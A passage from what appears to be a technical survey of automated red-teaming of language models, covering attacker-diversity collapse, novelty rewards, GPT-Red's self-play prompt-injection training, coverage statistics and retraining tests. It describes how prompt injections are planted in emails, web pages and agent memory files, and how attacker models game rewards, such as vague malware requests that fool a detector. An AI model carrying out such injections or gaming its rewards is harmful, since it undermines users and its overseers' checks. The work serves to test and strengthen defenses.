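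These shares can mislead, however, because the total number of successes rose about tenfold during training. Roughly 290 of 13,824 prompts succeeded by format transformation in the first three updates, compared with roughly 880 of 13,824 in the last three. Training therefore found more format failures, even though it focused mostly on other kinds of attack. Nothing in the attacker model's instructions or reward favoured format changes, so a developer who wants to know about formats would have to restrict the attacker to them.

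The ADR figures should be treated with caution. They come from 25 of the 26 requests, because the untrained attacker wrote too few valid prompts for the other one. Tava ended training earlier than planned, partly to save money, but decided to do so after seeing that the confidence intervals in all three runs had fallen below 0.75. Stopping at a favourable moment makes a result look more certain than it is, and ADR fluctuates. In one run it recovered from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates. The prompts also grew longer, and longer prompts tend to have closer embeddings, which accounts for some of the fall in ADR. When Tava compared prompts of similar length, the intervals extended above 0.75 but stayed below 1. Some narrowing is therefore well supported for these requests and models, but its exact size is uncertain.

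### Tracing the cause

Co-training might have caused the narrowing by closing off one kind of attack after another until few remained. Tava tested this in a follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), running each of three versions once.

| Version | ADR after 12 attacker updates | ADR after 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Co-trained, as before | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Defender frozen | 0.50 | 0.52 |
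| Co-trained, attacker's learning rate halved | 0.995 | 0.71 |

The attacker's attacks became less diverse even when the defender never changed, and this happened sooner than when the defender was trained. Training the defender seems to have delayed this loss without preventing it. The slower attacker kept more of its diversity but was less successful, and it had still lost almost 30% by the end.

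At the first update, successful attacks were already more alike than attacks in general, so rewarding success favoured a narrower group from the start. Late in the co-trained run, 83–88% of the attacker's prompts began with the same four words. Those prompts succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 52% for prompts with other openings. As in the simplified model, the attacker had largely stopped using alternatives that worked nearly as well.

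Tava concludes that the narrowing probably comes from the success-only reward, but doesn't claim to have proved it. All three versions used that reward, so the experiment couldn't show what happens without it. Each version was also run only once, which is very little evidence. The co-trained and frozen versions had identical settings until after the second update, yet their ADRs already differed by 0.16 at that point. A direct test would be to change the reward and check whether diversity survives at the same level of success.

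### Rewards for being different

Researchers had proposed such changes before these experiments. In 2024, Hong and colleagues added a novelty objective to the attacker's training in a method called curiosity-driven red-teaming, and Beutel and colleagues rewarded attacks that differed from earlier attempts. In the simplest form of this idea,

reward = success + λ × novelty,

where novelty is the prompt's distance from some set of other prompts and λ sets how much that distance is worth. If λ is too small, the attacker narrows as before. If it is too large, the attacker can earn more from strange failures than from familiar successes.

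*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* shows that rewarding diversity can have unpredictable effects. Its attacker, Qwen3-8B, received −0.2 for output in the wrong layout, 0 for a failed attack and a positive reward for a successful one. In some runs, a second term of equal weight rewarded low average cosine similarity to a fixed set of attacks that the untrained model had written. In one run, the added term slightly lowered the success rate on goals seen in training, but raised it on new goals and made the successful attacks more diverse than the untrained model's. In another, which used the settings that had worked best without the term, training collapsed and the attacker almost never succeeded.

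The paper doesn't explain the collapse, though it suggests that more tuning might prevent it. The size of the rewards may have contributed. The paper gives the reward for success as 1.0 in its main results but 0.2 in its account of this experiment. If 0.2 is correct, and the program subtracts the similarity from the reward, then a failed attack with a similarity of 0.2 earns −0.2, while a successful one with a similarity of 0.5 earns −0.3. The attacker would then do better to fail in an unusual way. This can't be the whole explanation, because the run that went well is listed with the same values.

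A fixed comparison set also fails to penalise new prompts for resembling one another, because it rewards only their distance from the old prompts. If the set contained only plain questions about business ideas, an attacker that always asked for a record would get the full novelty reward every time.

The general-purpose model's instructions are a second source of variety. Each names a specific example of the goal and a way to disguise the request, both written beforehand by a larger model. Even without a novelty term, the best trained attacker's successful prompts were only slightly less diverse than the untrained model's, while its success rate rose from 34% to 85% on the goals it trained on and from 21% to 29% on new ones. Among the trained attackers, the more successful ones also produced more diverse attacks, so success and diversity don't always conflict. Tava deliberately left all strategies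 out of the attacker's instructions. The experiments differ in too many other ways to show that the instructions kept the attacks diverse, but the same method would suit a format search well. The developers could draw a combination from the format space for each prompt and instruct the attacker to use it. Training could then not remove a format such as verse from the instructions, although the attacker might learn to ignore them.

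### Choosing diverse training examples

Jailbreak-Zero promotes diversity without changing the reward. Hu and colleagues train their attacker by direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of prompts and makes the better one in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. They start with 5,000 successful prompts for each category of harm, then repeatedly find the two with the most similar embeddings and delete one, until 2,000 remain. They then pair each remaining prompt with an unsuccessful one.

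The attackers were tested on Llama 3.1 8B, and a prompt counted as successful only if all five sampled replies were unsafe. Diversity is the number of distinct clusters among up to 1,000 successful prompts, averaged over 14 categories of harm.

| Attacker | Success rate | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 21.1% | 196 |
| Trained on 2,000 successes chosen at random | 56.2% | 182 |
| Trained on 2,000 selected from 3,000 | 54.9% | 216 |
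| Trained on 2,000 selected from 5,000 | 52.5% | 346 |

Training on randomly chosen successes made the attacker slightly less diverse, a milder form of the tendency that Tava found. Removing near-duplicates from a larger pool nearly doubled the number of clusters and lowered the success rate by less than four percentage points. This is the clearest measured gain among these methods, although the number of harm categories with a success rate above 10% fell from 13 to 12.

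Hu and colleagues also tried a method that needs no training. The attacker writes half of its prompts as usual. For each of the rest, the program shows the attacker one successful prompt and tells it to propose a different topic. The number of clusters rose from 196 to 225, but the success rate fell from 21.1% to 16.3%.

In both methods, diversity means diversity of topic. If an attacker asked about the same crime in prose, in verse and in a table, the three prompts might well fall into one cluster, and the selection step might delete two. To get diversity of format, the assistant's developers would have to replace the embeddings with format labels and keep, for example, an equal number of successful prompts for each genre and layout. In the method without training, they could tell the attacker to keep the idea and propose a different format.

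### Can attackers game a diversity reward?

An attacker model can be trained to raise its score on any measure of difference that a program can compute. *AutoPI* warns that surface edits can game embedding and token distances, citing a trained attacker called RL-Hammer. This is a brief remark about another system's results, so it is better evidence that gaming can happen than of how common it is.

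Other results make the warning plausible. In early experiments for the general-purpose model, an attacker trained to elicit malware learned to ask vaguely for a script "for security purposes". The detector that set its reward only checked whether the reply contained code, so a harmless script counted as a success. A novelty reward can also be gamed in the same way if it measures something easier to change than the attack itself.

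Shared wording is easy to change. In Tava's follow-up, a diversity measure based on shared three-word phrases stayed between 98% and 104% of its starting value throughout training, even as the embeddings became more similar and one opening became dominant. The attacker was not being trained to raise that measure, so it was not gaming it. But a reward based on the measure would have reflected almost no loss of diversity and given the attacker little incentive to change.

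In format testing, the obvious way for an attacker to game the novelty reward would be to make superficial changes. It could ask for a record every time and vary only the field names, or put "in the style of a letter" at the top of a request for a record. Developers can make this harder by having a separate model label the format of each reply, and by giving the novelty reward only to prompts that draw unwarranted praise. The second rule also removes the incentive to fail in unusual ways. But the attacker then gets no novelty reward until its first success, so the reward won't help it find a rare leak. A varied set of successes also wouldn't show how much of the format space the attacker had tried.

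### GPT-Red and a population of defenders

GPT-Red, which OpenAI described in July 2026, combines the methods above. It revises its attacks within a conversation, and reinforcement learning updates its weights while its defenders train alongside it. Wallace and colleagues trained it from GPT-5.5, with about as much computation as OpenAI recently used for reinforcement learning on a production model. They call this the largest documented safety training run. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6.

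Most of the training concerns prompt injection. The attacker plants a hostile instruction in something that an AI agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a file, or puts it in a chat message that tries to override the developer's instructions. One round of self-play works like this:

1. Choose a task, a defender, a place where the attacker may insert text, and a goal, such as making the agent reveal simulated private data.
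2. Let the attacker try drafts on the defender, study the results and submit one final attack.
3. Check that the attack obeys the rules. An invalid attack earns no reward.
4. Insert the attack and let the defender carry on with its task.
5. Reward the attacker for achieving its goal, and the defender for resisting and completing the original task.
6. Update both models.

In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Wallace and colleagues report that training against many defenders made it look for each one's weaknesses, especially when the defenders were robust to different kinds of attack. In one experiment, they trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders and tried the attacks it found for each one on the other eight. The attacks often failed, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to individual defenders. The researchers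 also found that attackers trained without a learning defender did worse against unfamiliar models and were more likely to repeat one strategy. This agrees with the faster narrowing in Tava's frozen version, although the paper's evidence on GPT-Red's own diversity comes largely from reading its attacks.

The validity checks are needed because rewarding an attacker for any success also rewards cheating, such as editing parts of the task that no real attacker could reach. GPT-Red's program therefore fixes where the attack goes, and may limit its length or require a certain layout. When the attack is meant to obtain harmful help in conversation, the program also rejects prompts that already contain the forbidden content and request only a superficial change, such as a translation. A format search needs a similar rule, because a prompt like "turn this compliment into verse" already contains the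 praise.

GPT-Red found more successful attacks against GPT-5.1 than human red-teamers did in a set of prompt-injection scenarios from a 2025 competition. Wallace and colleagues add that this doesn't make it generally better than people, who may come up with scenarios or kinds of attack that it doesn't.

These results bear only indirectly on format leaks. In a prompt injection, the model obeys text that it should have treated as data, whereas a format leak occurs when an honest user asks for an ordinary record and the model adds something nobody requested. An attacker that excels at prompt injection may have learned very little about which genres and layouts bring out flattery.

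Using several defenders should be easier to carry over. The developers could fine-tune several versions of the assistant, each with corrective examples in a different format, and train an attacker against all of them. An attacker that always asked for a record would do badly against the version corrected on records and have to try something else.

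## Coverage: how much of the format space has been tested

Coverage is how much of a stated format space a search has tested, and how thoroughly. If an attacker model tries 10,000 prompts on the assistant and finds no unwarranted praise, but nearly all of the prompts asked for letters, the result is hardly any evidence about whether the assistant gives unwarranted praise in verse. Coverage also depends on which space is stated, so a search can test everything on a short list and still miss most of the formats that users request.

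### Coverage, diversity and success rate

Diversity is how much the prompts differ from one another, whatever share of the space they occupy. The success rate, in this comparison, is the share of prompts that draw unwarranted praise. Each of the three can be high while the other two are low:

| Search | Coverage | Diversity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 requests for bulleted lists, in a space that contains only three bullet shapes | 100% | low | 0% |
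| 20 very different forms from the small format space of 1,344 variants | 1.5% | high | 0% |
| 500 requests for one kind of record, with only the field names changed, from the same 1,344 | under 0.1% | low | 90% |

The search over bullet shapes has complete coverage only because its stated space is tiny. The 500 records prove that the assistant leaks, but they provide no evidence about letters or verse. Testing 20 varied forms is a reasonable first look. Twenty random draws from the 1,344 variants would reveal flattery 82% of the time if the assistant flatters users in a third of all records, but only about 4% of the time if it does so in just one form of answer.

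### What the usual formulas leave out

For a search with an archive, the simplest measure is

cell coverage = filled cells / all cells.

The quality-diversity score, or QD-score, adds up the fitness of the stored prompts:

QD-score = the sum of f(x_z) over all filled cells z,

where x_z is the prompt stored in cell z. The three-by-three archive worked by hand earlier ended with four filled cells, which scored 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. Its cell coverage is 4/9, or 44%, and its QD-score is 1.7.

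Cell coverage counts a cell the same whether it was tested once or a thousand times. It also depends on what counts as filled. MAP-Elites fills an empty cell with any prompt that lands there, but some red-teaming papers count a cell only if an attack succeeded in it. Under that stricter rule, a search for flattery in an assistant that never flatters anyone would have zero coverage, however thorough the search was.

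The QD-score combines the number of weak spots with their severity, so very different archives can have the same total. Nine cells that each score 0.19 total 1.7, the same as the hand-worked archive, but they contain only faint warmth, while the hand-worked archive contains a serious leak in verse. The QD-score also doesn't measure how much has been tested, since it stays at zero for an assistant that never flatters anyone, whether after one test or ten thousand.

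Diversity measures usually do without cells. The average cosine distance used in Attack Diversity Retention can be written, for k prompts with embeddings x_i of length 1, as

mean pairwise distance = [2 / (k(k − 1))] × the sum of (1 − x_i · x_j) over all pairs i < j.

Different sets of prompts can have the same mean distance. If ten prompts form two groups of five identical prompts, with a distance of 1 between the groups, then 25 of the 45 pairs join different groups and the mean distance is 0.56. Ten different prompts, each 0.56 away from every other, have the same mean. *AutoPI* also reports the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct prompts and does distinguish these sets, scoring the first 2 and the second 6. To compute it, the similarity matrix is divided by the number of prompts, and the score is the exponential of the entropy of the resulting eigenvalues. Neither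 measure accounts for the size of the format space, so neither would show that the set contained no requests for a record.

### How many clean tests a cell needs

Mitra's searches filled 36 of 216 cells, a cell coverage of 17%. This is a lower limit on the share of reachable cells filled, and the true share could be much higher because some cells may be impossible to fill. Prompt length, the third descriptor alongside strategy and encoding, probably depends largely on the other two. If each of the 36 strategy-encoding pairs could produce prompts of only one length, 36 filled cells would be a full archive. That probably doesn't fully explain the low coverage, since Mitra reports only "10+" different pairs per model.

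The archives stopped gaining cells around the 20th of 30 generations, and Mitra takes this as a sign that the budget was large enough. However, a search also stops gaining cells when its mutations keep leading back to cells it has already filled, and the curve of filled cells looks the same in either case.

The number of tests per cell is more informative. If each test in a cell independently has probability p of producing a leak, then n tests are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest leak rate that n clean tests fail to rule out at 95% confidence:

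p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is close to 3/n when n is large.

| Clean tests in the cell | Leak rates ruled out |
|---|---|
| 4 | above 53% |
| 25 | above 11.3% |
| 100 | above 3.0% |
| 299 | above 1.0% |
| 730 | above 0.41% |

Mitra ran about 900 tests per model. If these were spread evenly over the 36 strategy-encoding pairs, each pair would get 25, and a pair with no hits could still succeed up to 11% of the time. Over all 216 cells, that is about four tests each, which rules out almost nothing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied in none of the cells, but even with a perfect judge and an even spread, some pair could still work one time in ten. The search chose its parents from the archive, so some pairs probably had fewer than 25 tests.

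The 11% limit needs no correction for the number of pairs. If every test in every pair is clean, the limit holds even for the pair that leaks most, because leaks in other pairs would only have made a fully clean result less likely.

A tester would need about 730 tests with no leaks to rule out a leak rate of 0.41%, the rate that remained in GPT-4o after benign retraining, and those tests would have to be in the cell where the leak occurs. Testing each of 36 pairs 730 times takes 26,280 tests, and doing the same for each of the 1,344 variants in the small format space takes nearly a million.

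### Covering every pair of choices

Combinatorial testing, a method from software engineering, reduces the number of combinations a tester has to try. It assumes that most faults depend on only a few settings at once. Five axes with six values each give 6⁵ = 7,776 combinations. Testing every pair of values together, such as verse with Morse code or a record with French, takes far fewer tests, because each test contains ten pairs.

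With five axes of six values each, any two axes have 36 pairs of values and each test covers one of them, so covering every pair takes at least 36 tests. Exactly 36 is impossible because it would solve Euler's puzzle of arranging 36 officers by rank and regiment, which has no solution, but a few extra tests are enough. Testers call a set of tests that covers every combination of values on any t axes a covering array of strength t. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists several programs that generate covering arrays, including ACTS and PICT.

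A small array for the assistant has three axes with two values each. Four tests cover every pair, compared with eight for every combination:

| Test | Genre | Layout | Persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | letter | paragraphs | the assistant |
| 2 | letter | record | an accountant |
| 3 | verse | paragraphs | an accountant |
| 4 | verse | record | the assistant |

If the assistant flatters users only when an accountant speaks in verse inside a record, all four tests will miss it, because the array includes each pair of those values but never all three together. With five axes of six values, any three axes have 216 combinations, and 36 tests contain at most 36 of them, so a leak that needs three particular values has at most a one in six chance of appearing. Covering every combination of three values takes at least 216 tests.

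*Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, a 2018 paper, cites studies of real software in which combinations of two to four inputs were enough to find more than 90% of failures. It also recommends adding random tests, in case a fault needs more inputs than the array covers. The 90% figure may not hold for language models, because a model may leak in only some of its replies to a given combination, while ordinary software usually fails every time it receives a faulty one. If the assistant leaks 30% of the time under a certain pair of values, the tester needs nine replies to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Nine replies to each of 36 tests make 324, still far fewer than 7,776.

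Some spaces contain invalid combinations, such as bulleted lists in Morse code. For these spaces, *A Survey of Constrained Combinatorial Testing* (2019) defines a version of the covering array in which every test obeys the constraints and the tests together cover every valid combination of the chosen strength.

*M³-Test* (2026) points out that, for systems that answer questions about images, the strength of a "pairwise coverage" claim also depends on how testers divide the format space into axes. The 288 forms of answer described earlier vary along six axes, with 4, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 options. If every form is valid, covering every pair of options from different axes takes at least 4 × 3 = 12 tests. If the developers instead merge genre, layout and persona into one "style" axis with 36 options, and the other three axes into one with eight, it takes all 288. Developers could therefore truthfully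 report full pairwise coverage after about a dozen tests or after 288, depending on how they define the axes.

### Estimating how many kinds of leak remain unseen

Covering arrays work only if the developers can list the options in advance. Good–Turing estimation starts instead from the kinds of thing a sample happened to contain and estimates the chance that the next draw will be of a new kind. I. J. Good published it in 1953, and *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts that it came out of his work with Alan Turing on codebreaking at Bletchley Park. The estimate is

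U = f₁ / n,

where n is the number of draws and f₁ is the number of kinds that occurred exactly once. Kinds seen once are the ones the sample nearly missed, so if there are many of them, there are probably others that it did miss.

Suppose the developers draw 500 prompts at random from their format space and 40 replies contain unwarranted praise. They sort these 40 leaks into ten kinds, according to where the praise appears and how the assistant phrases it. The kinds occur 13, 10, 5, 4, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 times. Four kinds occurred once, so the chance that the next prompt produces a new kind of leak is about 4/500, or 0.8%. About one in ten further leaks would be of a new kind. A related formula, Chao's lower bound, estimates that at least f₁²/(2f₂) kinds remain unseen, where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of kinds that occurred once and twice. Here that is 16/4 = 4.

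*STADS* (2018) applied these estimates to software testing by treating kinds of program behaviour as species. Its method estimates the remaining risk even when testers have found no vulnerability. The estimate is informative only if they also count harmless kinds of behaviour. If the developers counted only kinds of leak and found none, f₁ and U would both be zero, which would look like proof of safety.

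Developers could sort all 500 clean replies into kinds. If 12 kinds occurred only once, Good–Turing puts the chance that the next reply is a new kind at about 2.4% (12/500). If any leak would count as a new kind, the estimated chance of a leak is no higher than that. But the zero-hit formula already gives an upper limit of 0.6% for 500 clean tests, so Good–Turing is more useful once a search has found some leaks and the developers want to know whether to keep looking.

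All of these calculations assume that each test is an independent draw from the same distribution. Adaptive searches break this assumption, which can make the estimate too low or too high. Suppose a search returns to the four kinds of leak it had seen once and produces 25 more examples of each. Now f₁ and the estimate are both zero, although the search has explored no new part of the format space. A search that avoids everything it has already found leaves many kinds with a single example, which pushes the estimate up. The developers can avoid both errors by reserving some tests for random draws and calculating U from those alone.

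Even then, the estimate applies only to the distribution they drew from. A format that is one of 1,344 variants in a random search may account for a third of what programmers request. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) offers a useful extension for systems in use, estimating the total probability of situations observed fewer than some minimum number of times, including those never observed. The assistant's developers could take a sample of real requests and estimate how much of their traffic comes in formats too rare in the sample to support any conclusion.

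### Counting techniques that succeed

*AutoPI* measures coverage against PIAtlas, the taxonomy that guides its attacks. PIAtlas sorts prompt injections by how the attacker constructs the planted text, and its 132 sub-techniques belong to 34 techniques in six classes. An attacker covers a technique if at least one of its successful attacks uses it. These are results against the open model Qwen3.6-35B on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks for AI agents:

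| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques covered, of 34 | Techniques in 98 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, working through the taxonomy | 42.9% | 31 | 22.9 |
| AutoPI, reworking one strong attack | 68.2% | 20 | 14.9 |
| PIMiner, which draws on a library of strategies | 57.3% | 22 | 20.4 |
| Climbing the Hill, trained by reinforcement learning | 84.1% | 21 | 16.5 |

The attacker that broke the most scenarios covered ten fewer techniques than one that broke half as many scenarios. The last column compares attackers at equal numbers of successes, because an attacker with more successes has more chances to show a new technique.

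AutoPI writes its attacks from the same taxonomy used to score them, so its lead could be circular. To reduce this risk, three separate calls to Claude Opus 5.5 labelled each successful attack without being told which attacker wrote it, and a label counted if two of the three agreed. A single call had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.87 for sub-techniques when checked against one researcher's decisions on disputed labels. The independent labels were necessary because only 73% of the successful attacks written for a given sub-technique showed it.

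Embedding distances, which don't use the taxonomy, gave a less clear result. Over all scenarios, AutoPI's attacks were about as far apart as PIMiner's by one embedding model and closer together by another. On the scenarios that a simple stock attack had failed to break, AutoPI's attacks were farther apart by both models. Its wider coverage of techniques is fairly well supported, but its attacks aren't more varied by every measure.

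The measure also favours attacks that combine many techniques. On a smaller benchmark, PIMiner and AutoPI each had eight successes, but PIMiner covered about 17 techniques and AutoPI about nine, because an average PIMiner attack had five technique labels and an AutoPI attack fewer than two. Format testers would face the same problem. For example, a single flattering letter in French verse would count as coverage of French, letters and verse, although perhaps only one of them caused the flattery.

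In *AutoRedClaw*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) use coverage both to steer the search and to score it. They test AI agents that keep instructions and memories in files between sessions. Some attacks plant hostile text in those files, while others test what the agent does once the text is there. The system crosses nine kinds of risk with twelve attack strategies, giving 108 combinations. It keeps a count of the samples in each combination and a summary of overused patterns, and instructs the attack-writing model to favour neglected combinations and avoid those patterns.

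Before counting a case, the system checks that it has a definite success condition, that this condition isn't already met at the start, and that the agent would come across the hostile text during its task. It then runs the case on a test agent and keeps it if the attack works.

Li and colleagues report that the first 500 successful attacks covered more than 65 of the 108 pairings for planting text and more than 95 for acting on it. How evenly the attacks were spread depends on what the 500 counts. If it means 500 successes of each type, the attacks were heavily clustered, because assigning that many uniformly at random would cover about 107 pairings. But the accompanying chart plots coverage against generated samples, so the 500 may include failed attempts. At the success rates reported later, 20.1% for planting text and 46.1% for acting on it, 500 generated samples of each type would include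 about 100 and 230 successes. Assigned uniformly at random, those would cover about 66 and 95 pairings, almost exactly the reported figures. In that case, the steering spread the attacks about as evenly as random assignment would.

Both systems count successes, so a missing technique or pairing, like an empty archive cell, may only mean that it wasn't tried enough. AutoPI normally stops testing a scenario after its first success, and 54 of the 132 sub-techniques appeared in none of its successful attacks on Qwen. Counts of successes are a good measure of how varied the known weaknesses are. To argue that a behaviour is gone, developers need the number of tests in each cell that didn't produce it, which these counts don't include.

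### Coverage inside the model

Another approach looks at what prompts activate inside the target. Researchers have long measured neuron coverage in small networks, meaning the share of artificial neurons that a set of test inputs activates. *M³-Test* notes that higher neuron coverage doesn't always go with finding more defects. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, try to measure only the activity that is relevant to safety:

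1. Run about 100 harmful prompts through the model and record its hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent the text in its middle layers.
2. Use principal component analysis to find the 64 directions along which these hidden states vary most.
3. Measure how strongly each prompt in the test set activates each direction.
4. Calculate six coverage scores from these activations.

Three of the scores treat directions separately, and three look at combinations. Pairwise concept coverage, for instance, is

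PCC = pairs of directions that some prompt activates together / all pairs of directions.

With 64 directions, there are 2,016 pairs.

To validate the scores, Wei and colleagues added different kinds of prompt to a set of plain harmful requests. A good score should rise for new harmful requests and successful jailbreaks, and barely move for paraphrases or harmless prompts. The table gives the average change over three open models, on two benchmarks of harmful requests:

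| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neuron coverage, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neuron coverage, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New harmful requests | +5.8% | +8.8% | +11.0% | +7.9% |
| Paraphrases | +1.7% | +7.8% | +6.7% | +21.7% |
| Harmless prompts | +0.8% | +21.6% | +2.7% | +43.3% |
| Successful jailbreaks | +7.7% | +9.6% | +17.9% | +12.9% |

RACC is clearly better at ignoring harmless prompts, but its sensitivity to jailbreaks is less certain. In a later check of the settings on the model Vicuna, jailbreaks at the default settings raised five of the six scores less than ordinary harmful requests did, on both benchmarks. The paper describes the opposite pattern. The pairwise score can also reach its ceiling too early. For a Qwen model, the plain requests alone brought it to 100%. On Vicuna, the prompt that added most to this score was an innocent-sounding question about protecting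 user data from hackers, which activated 276 pairs.

A more basic problem with using RACC for format testing is that it is designed so that paraphrases add no coverage, and a format search consists of the same request in many forms. If RACC worked perfectly, the chair-rental question in prose, in verse and as a request for a record might all count as one test. The developers could try calibrating it on a single question in many formats, so that the directions correspond to differences of form. They have access to the model's weights, which the method requires, but they would have to validate the new directions themselves. RACC also scores only the prompts, so its scores can help in choosing tests but can't show that the assistant passed any of them.

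### From full coverage to "no leak"

The developers might test every cell of their format space and find no unwarranted praise. To conclude that the assistant doesn't leak, they would need a reliable judge and enough tests, as with plain questions, but now they need enough tests in every cell. They also have to assume that their axes include whatever sets off a leak, and that prompts in the same cell behave alike.

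The assumption about the axes is the hardest to defend because a cue can be something nobody thought to vary, such as the mention of the sea in the experiment with poisonous fish recipes. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar problem, the "threat-model coverage gap", which is the difference between the population testers had in mind and the one a system actually serves. It compares this to medical trials that excluded women, where the procedure was valid for the participants but uninformative about everyone else.

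The developers can choose their axes by listing the layouts in their training batches and the formats in real requests, instead of relying on imagination. They can also ask a second team to draw up its own list without seeing the first, then test whatever the first list lacks. If those tests find no leaks, the result gives some support to the original axes, although both teams might have overlooked the same thing. The list also goes out of date. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) makes the general point that, when the range of possible attacks keeps growing, a defender may eventually deal with each attack and still never have complete coverage at any given time. The developers can avoid assuming that their axes are complete by claiming only that they found no leak in the stated space.

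Prompts in the same cell often don't behave alike. In the result with the 0.41% rate, all the misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions. Those two had an average rate of about 1.6%, which about 180 tests would have been enough to reveal. A tester who sent one of the other six questions 730 times would probably have seen no misaligned answers, even with the right format. Drawing a new request and a new wording at random for each test avoids this problem, because the zero-hit limit then applies to the average leak rate over the cell, whether or not prompts behave alike. But since the limit covers only the average, 25 clean tests of this kind are still compatible with one wording in ten drawing praise every time.

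A large number of tests can hide areas that were barely tested. *AutoPI* cites Google's tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash, which withstood an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios over 150 attempts. When the attacker could use only one technique, imitation conversation turns, the model withstood the attacker in only 36% of scenarios. The broader search had evidently not exhausted that technique.

Developers don't need to run 730 tests in every cell, because the right number depends on how often people use a format and how bad a leak would be. If the assistant fills in a million records a day, a leak rate of 0.41% means about 4,100 unearned compliments daily, so records need thousands of tests. For Morse code, which perhaps ten people a day request, ruling out rates above 11% may be enough.

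The developers can calculate how much the judge's errors weaken the limit. If the judge catches a share t of leaks in a given format, clean tests rule out only leak rates above about p_max/t. The developers can estimate t for each format by mixing replies known to contain praise into those the judge grades. If the judge catches 60% of the praise in verse, 25 clean poems rule out leak rates above 19% instead of 11%, and ruling out a 0.41% leak rate takes about 1,220 clean tests instead of 730. The planted praise should be as subtle as real leaks are likely to be, or the estimate of t will be too high.

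## Retraining on the leaks found, and searching again

When a search finds leaks, developers can write a good reply to each leaking prompt, add the prompts and replies to the training data, and fine-tune the model again. They then need to know whether retraining has removed the behaviour in all formats or only reduced the number of formats in which it appears.

Suppose the assistant's developers find 400 prompts that draw unwarranted praise, nearly all of them requests for records. They retrain the assistant on measured replies to those prompts, send the prompts again and find no praise. The assistant may have stopped flattering people, or it may have learned only to keep comment fields dry and still flatter people in verse. The success rate on the 400 prompts would be zero in either case, so it can't show which change occurred. The GPT-4o models that Dubiński and colleagues retrained on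 benign chat are a real but mild example of narrowing.

Retraining can also make a behaviour rarer in every format without eliminating it in any. To tell these outcomes apart, developers need prompts that differ in known ways from the ones they trained on.

### Rainbow Teaming before and after fine-tuning

An early experiment of this kind, from 2024, shows how much the choice of test matters. Samvelyan and colleagues built 15 archives against Llama 2-chat 7B, which gave them 1,500 harmful prompts. They used 12 archives for training and kept three for testing. A larger Llama model wrote a safe refusal for each training prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned the 7B model on these pairs.

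| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Success of the 300 test prompts, judged by GPT-4 | 92% | 0.3% |
| The same, judged by Llama Guard | 95% | 0.7% |
| Success of PAIR on JailbreakBench | 14% | 0% |
| Success of a fresh Rainbow Teaming search | 92% | 39% |
| Helpfulness score | 0.518 | 0.513 |

The 300 test prompts were new to the model, but they came from the same search as the training prompts, with the same ten attack styles and the same mutator. They had also evolved to beat the old model. When the researchers ran the search again on the retrained model, the prompts could adapt to it, and 39% of the final ones succeeded. A developer who had tested only on the original 300 prompts, where 0.3% succeeded, would have believed the problem was nearly solved.

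The fall from 92% to 39% is still a real improvement, because the search had 2,000 iterations both times. But the 39% could come from a leak that survives in some cells or from a weaker tendency to leak in all of them. The PAIR result is better evidence that the repair carried over to other attacks, since PAIR is a different method, but few PAIR attacks had worked before the retraining.

After retraining, scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge fell by less than one percentage point. The model also became slightly less helpful, which Samvelyan and colleagues attribute to training only on adversarial prompts. They expected that adding helpful examples would reverse this loss, and that repeated rounds of search and retraining would make the model more robust, but they tested neither.

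### GPT-5.6 after training against GPT-Red

OpenAI's 2026 work on GPT-Red used a much wider range of held-out tests. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out one dataset from each domain, such as web search, and all of agentic coding, where the model works on software with access to files and tools.

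| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| Stronger attacks, held-out datasets and agentic coding | resisted more than 50% of attacks on each, and up to 89% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red, with repeated access to the model | under 4% succeeded on average |
| Human attacks from a 2025 competition | none succeeded, after correction of one grading error |
| Attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning | resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

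On the hardest held-out set, up to half of the attacks may still have worked. Some of these apparent failures come from errors in the labels or rewards, which Wallace and colleagues say can keep any model from a perfect score.

The most dramatic rise, from 5.2% to 95.9%, is weaker evidence than it looks. The attacks came from an attacker that specialised in imitating a model's reasoning. GPT-Red also does this, so the attacks probably resemble those in the training data. GPT-5.1 is also several versions older and differs in many ways besides GPT-Red training. The Hacker News (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol had one sixth as many failures as GPT-5.5, a closer predecessor, on a benchmark of direct prompt injections.

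A separate, controlled experiment gives better evidence that the choice of attacker matters. Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against a fixed attacker, a fixed attacker that could revise its attacks, and an attacker that learned alongside the defender. The defender trained against the learning attacker was the most robust on held-out tests.

These tests did not include an unfamiliar attacker that was free to adapt to GPT-5.6, which would be a harder test. GPT-Red could adapt, but it had also supplied the training data. The human attacks came from other people, who wrote them for earlier models. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that attackers routinely find new attacks that work on new models, despite progress in this kind of training. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on images, conversations of several turns, and requests for harmful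 content, the last of which is closest to an ordinary format search.

### Holding out whole families of attack

*Antares-Smaug* (2026) shows that a repair can be uneven. It fine-tuned a model on four families of attack, then tested it on those four and nine others.

| Attack families | In training? | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text injections | yes | 20.0% | 0.4% |
| Other injected sentences | no | 33.4% | 3.4% |
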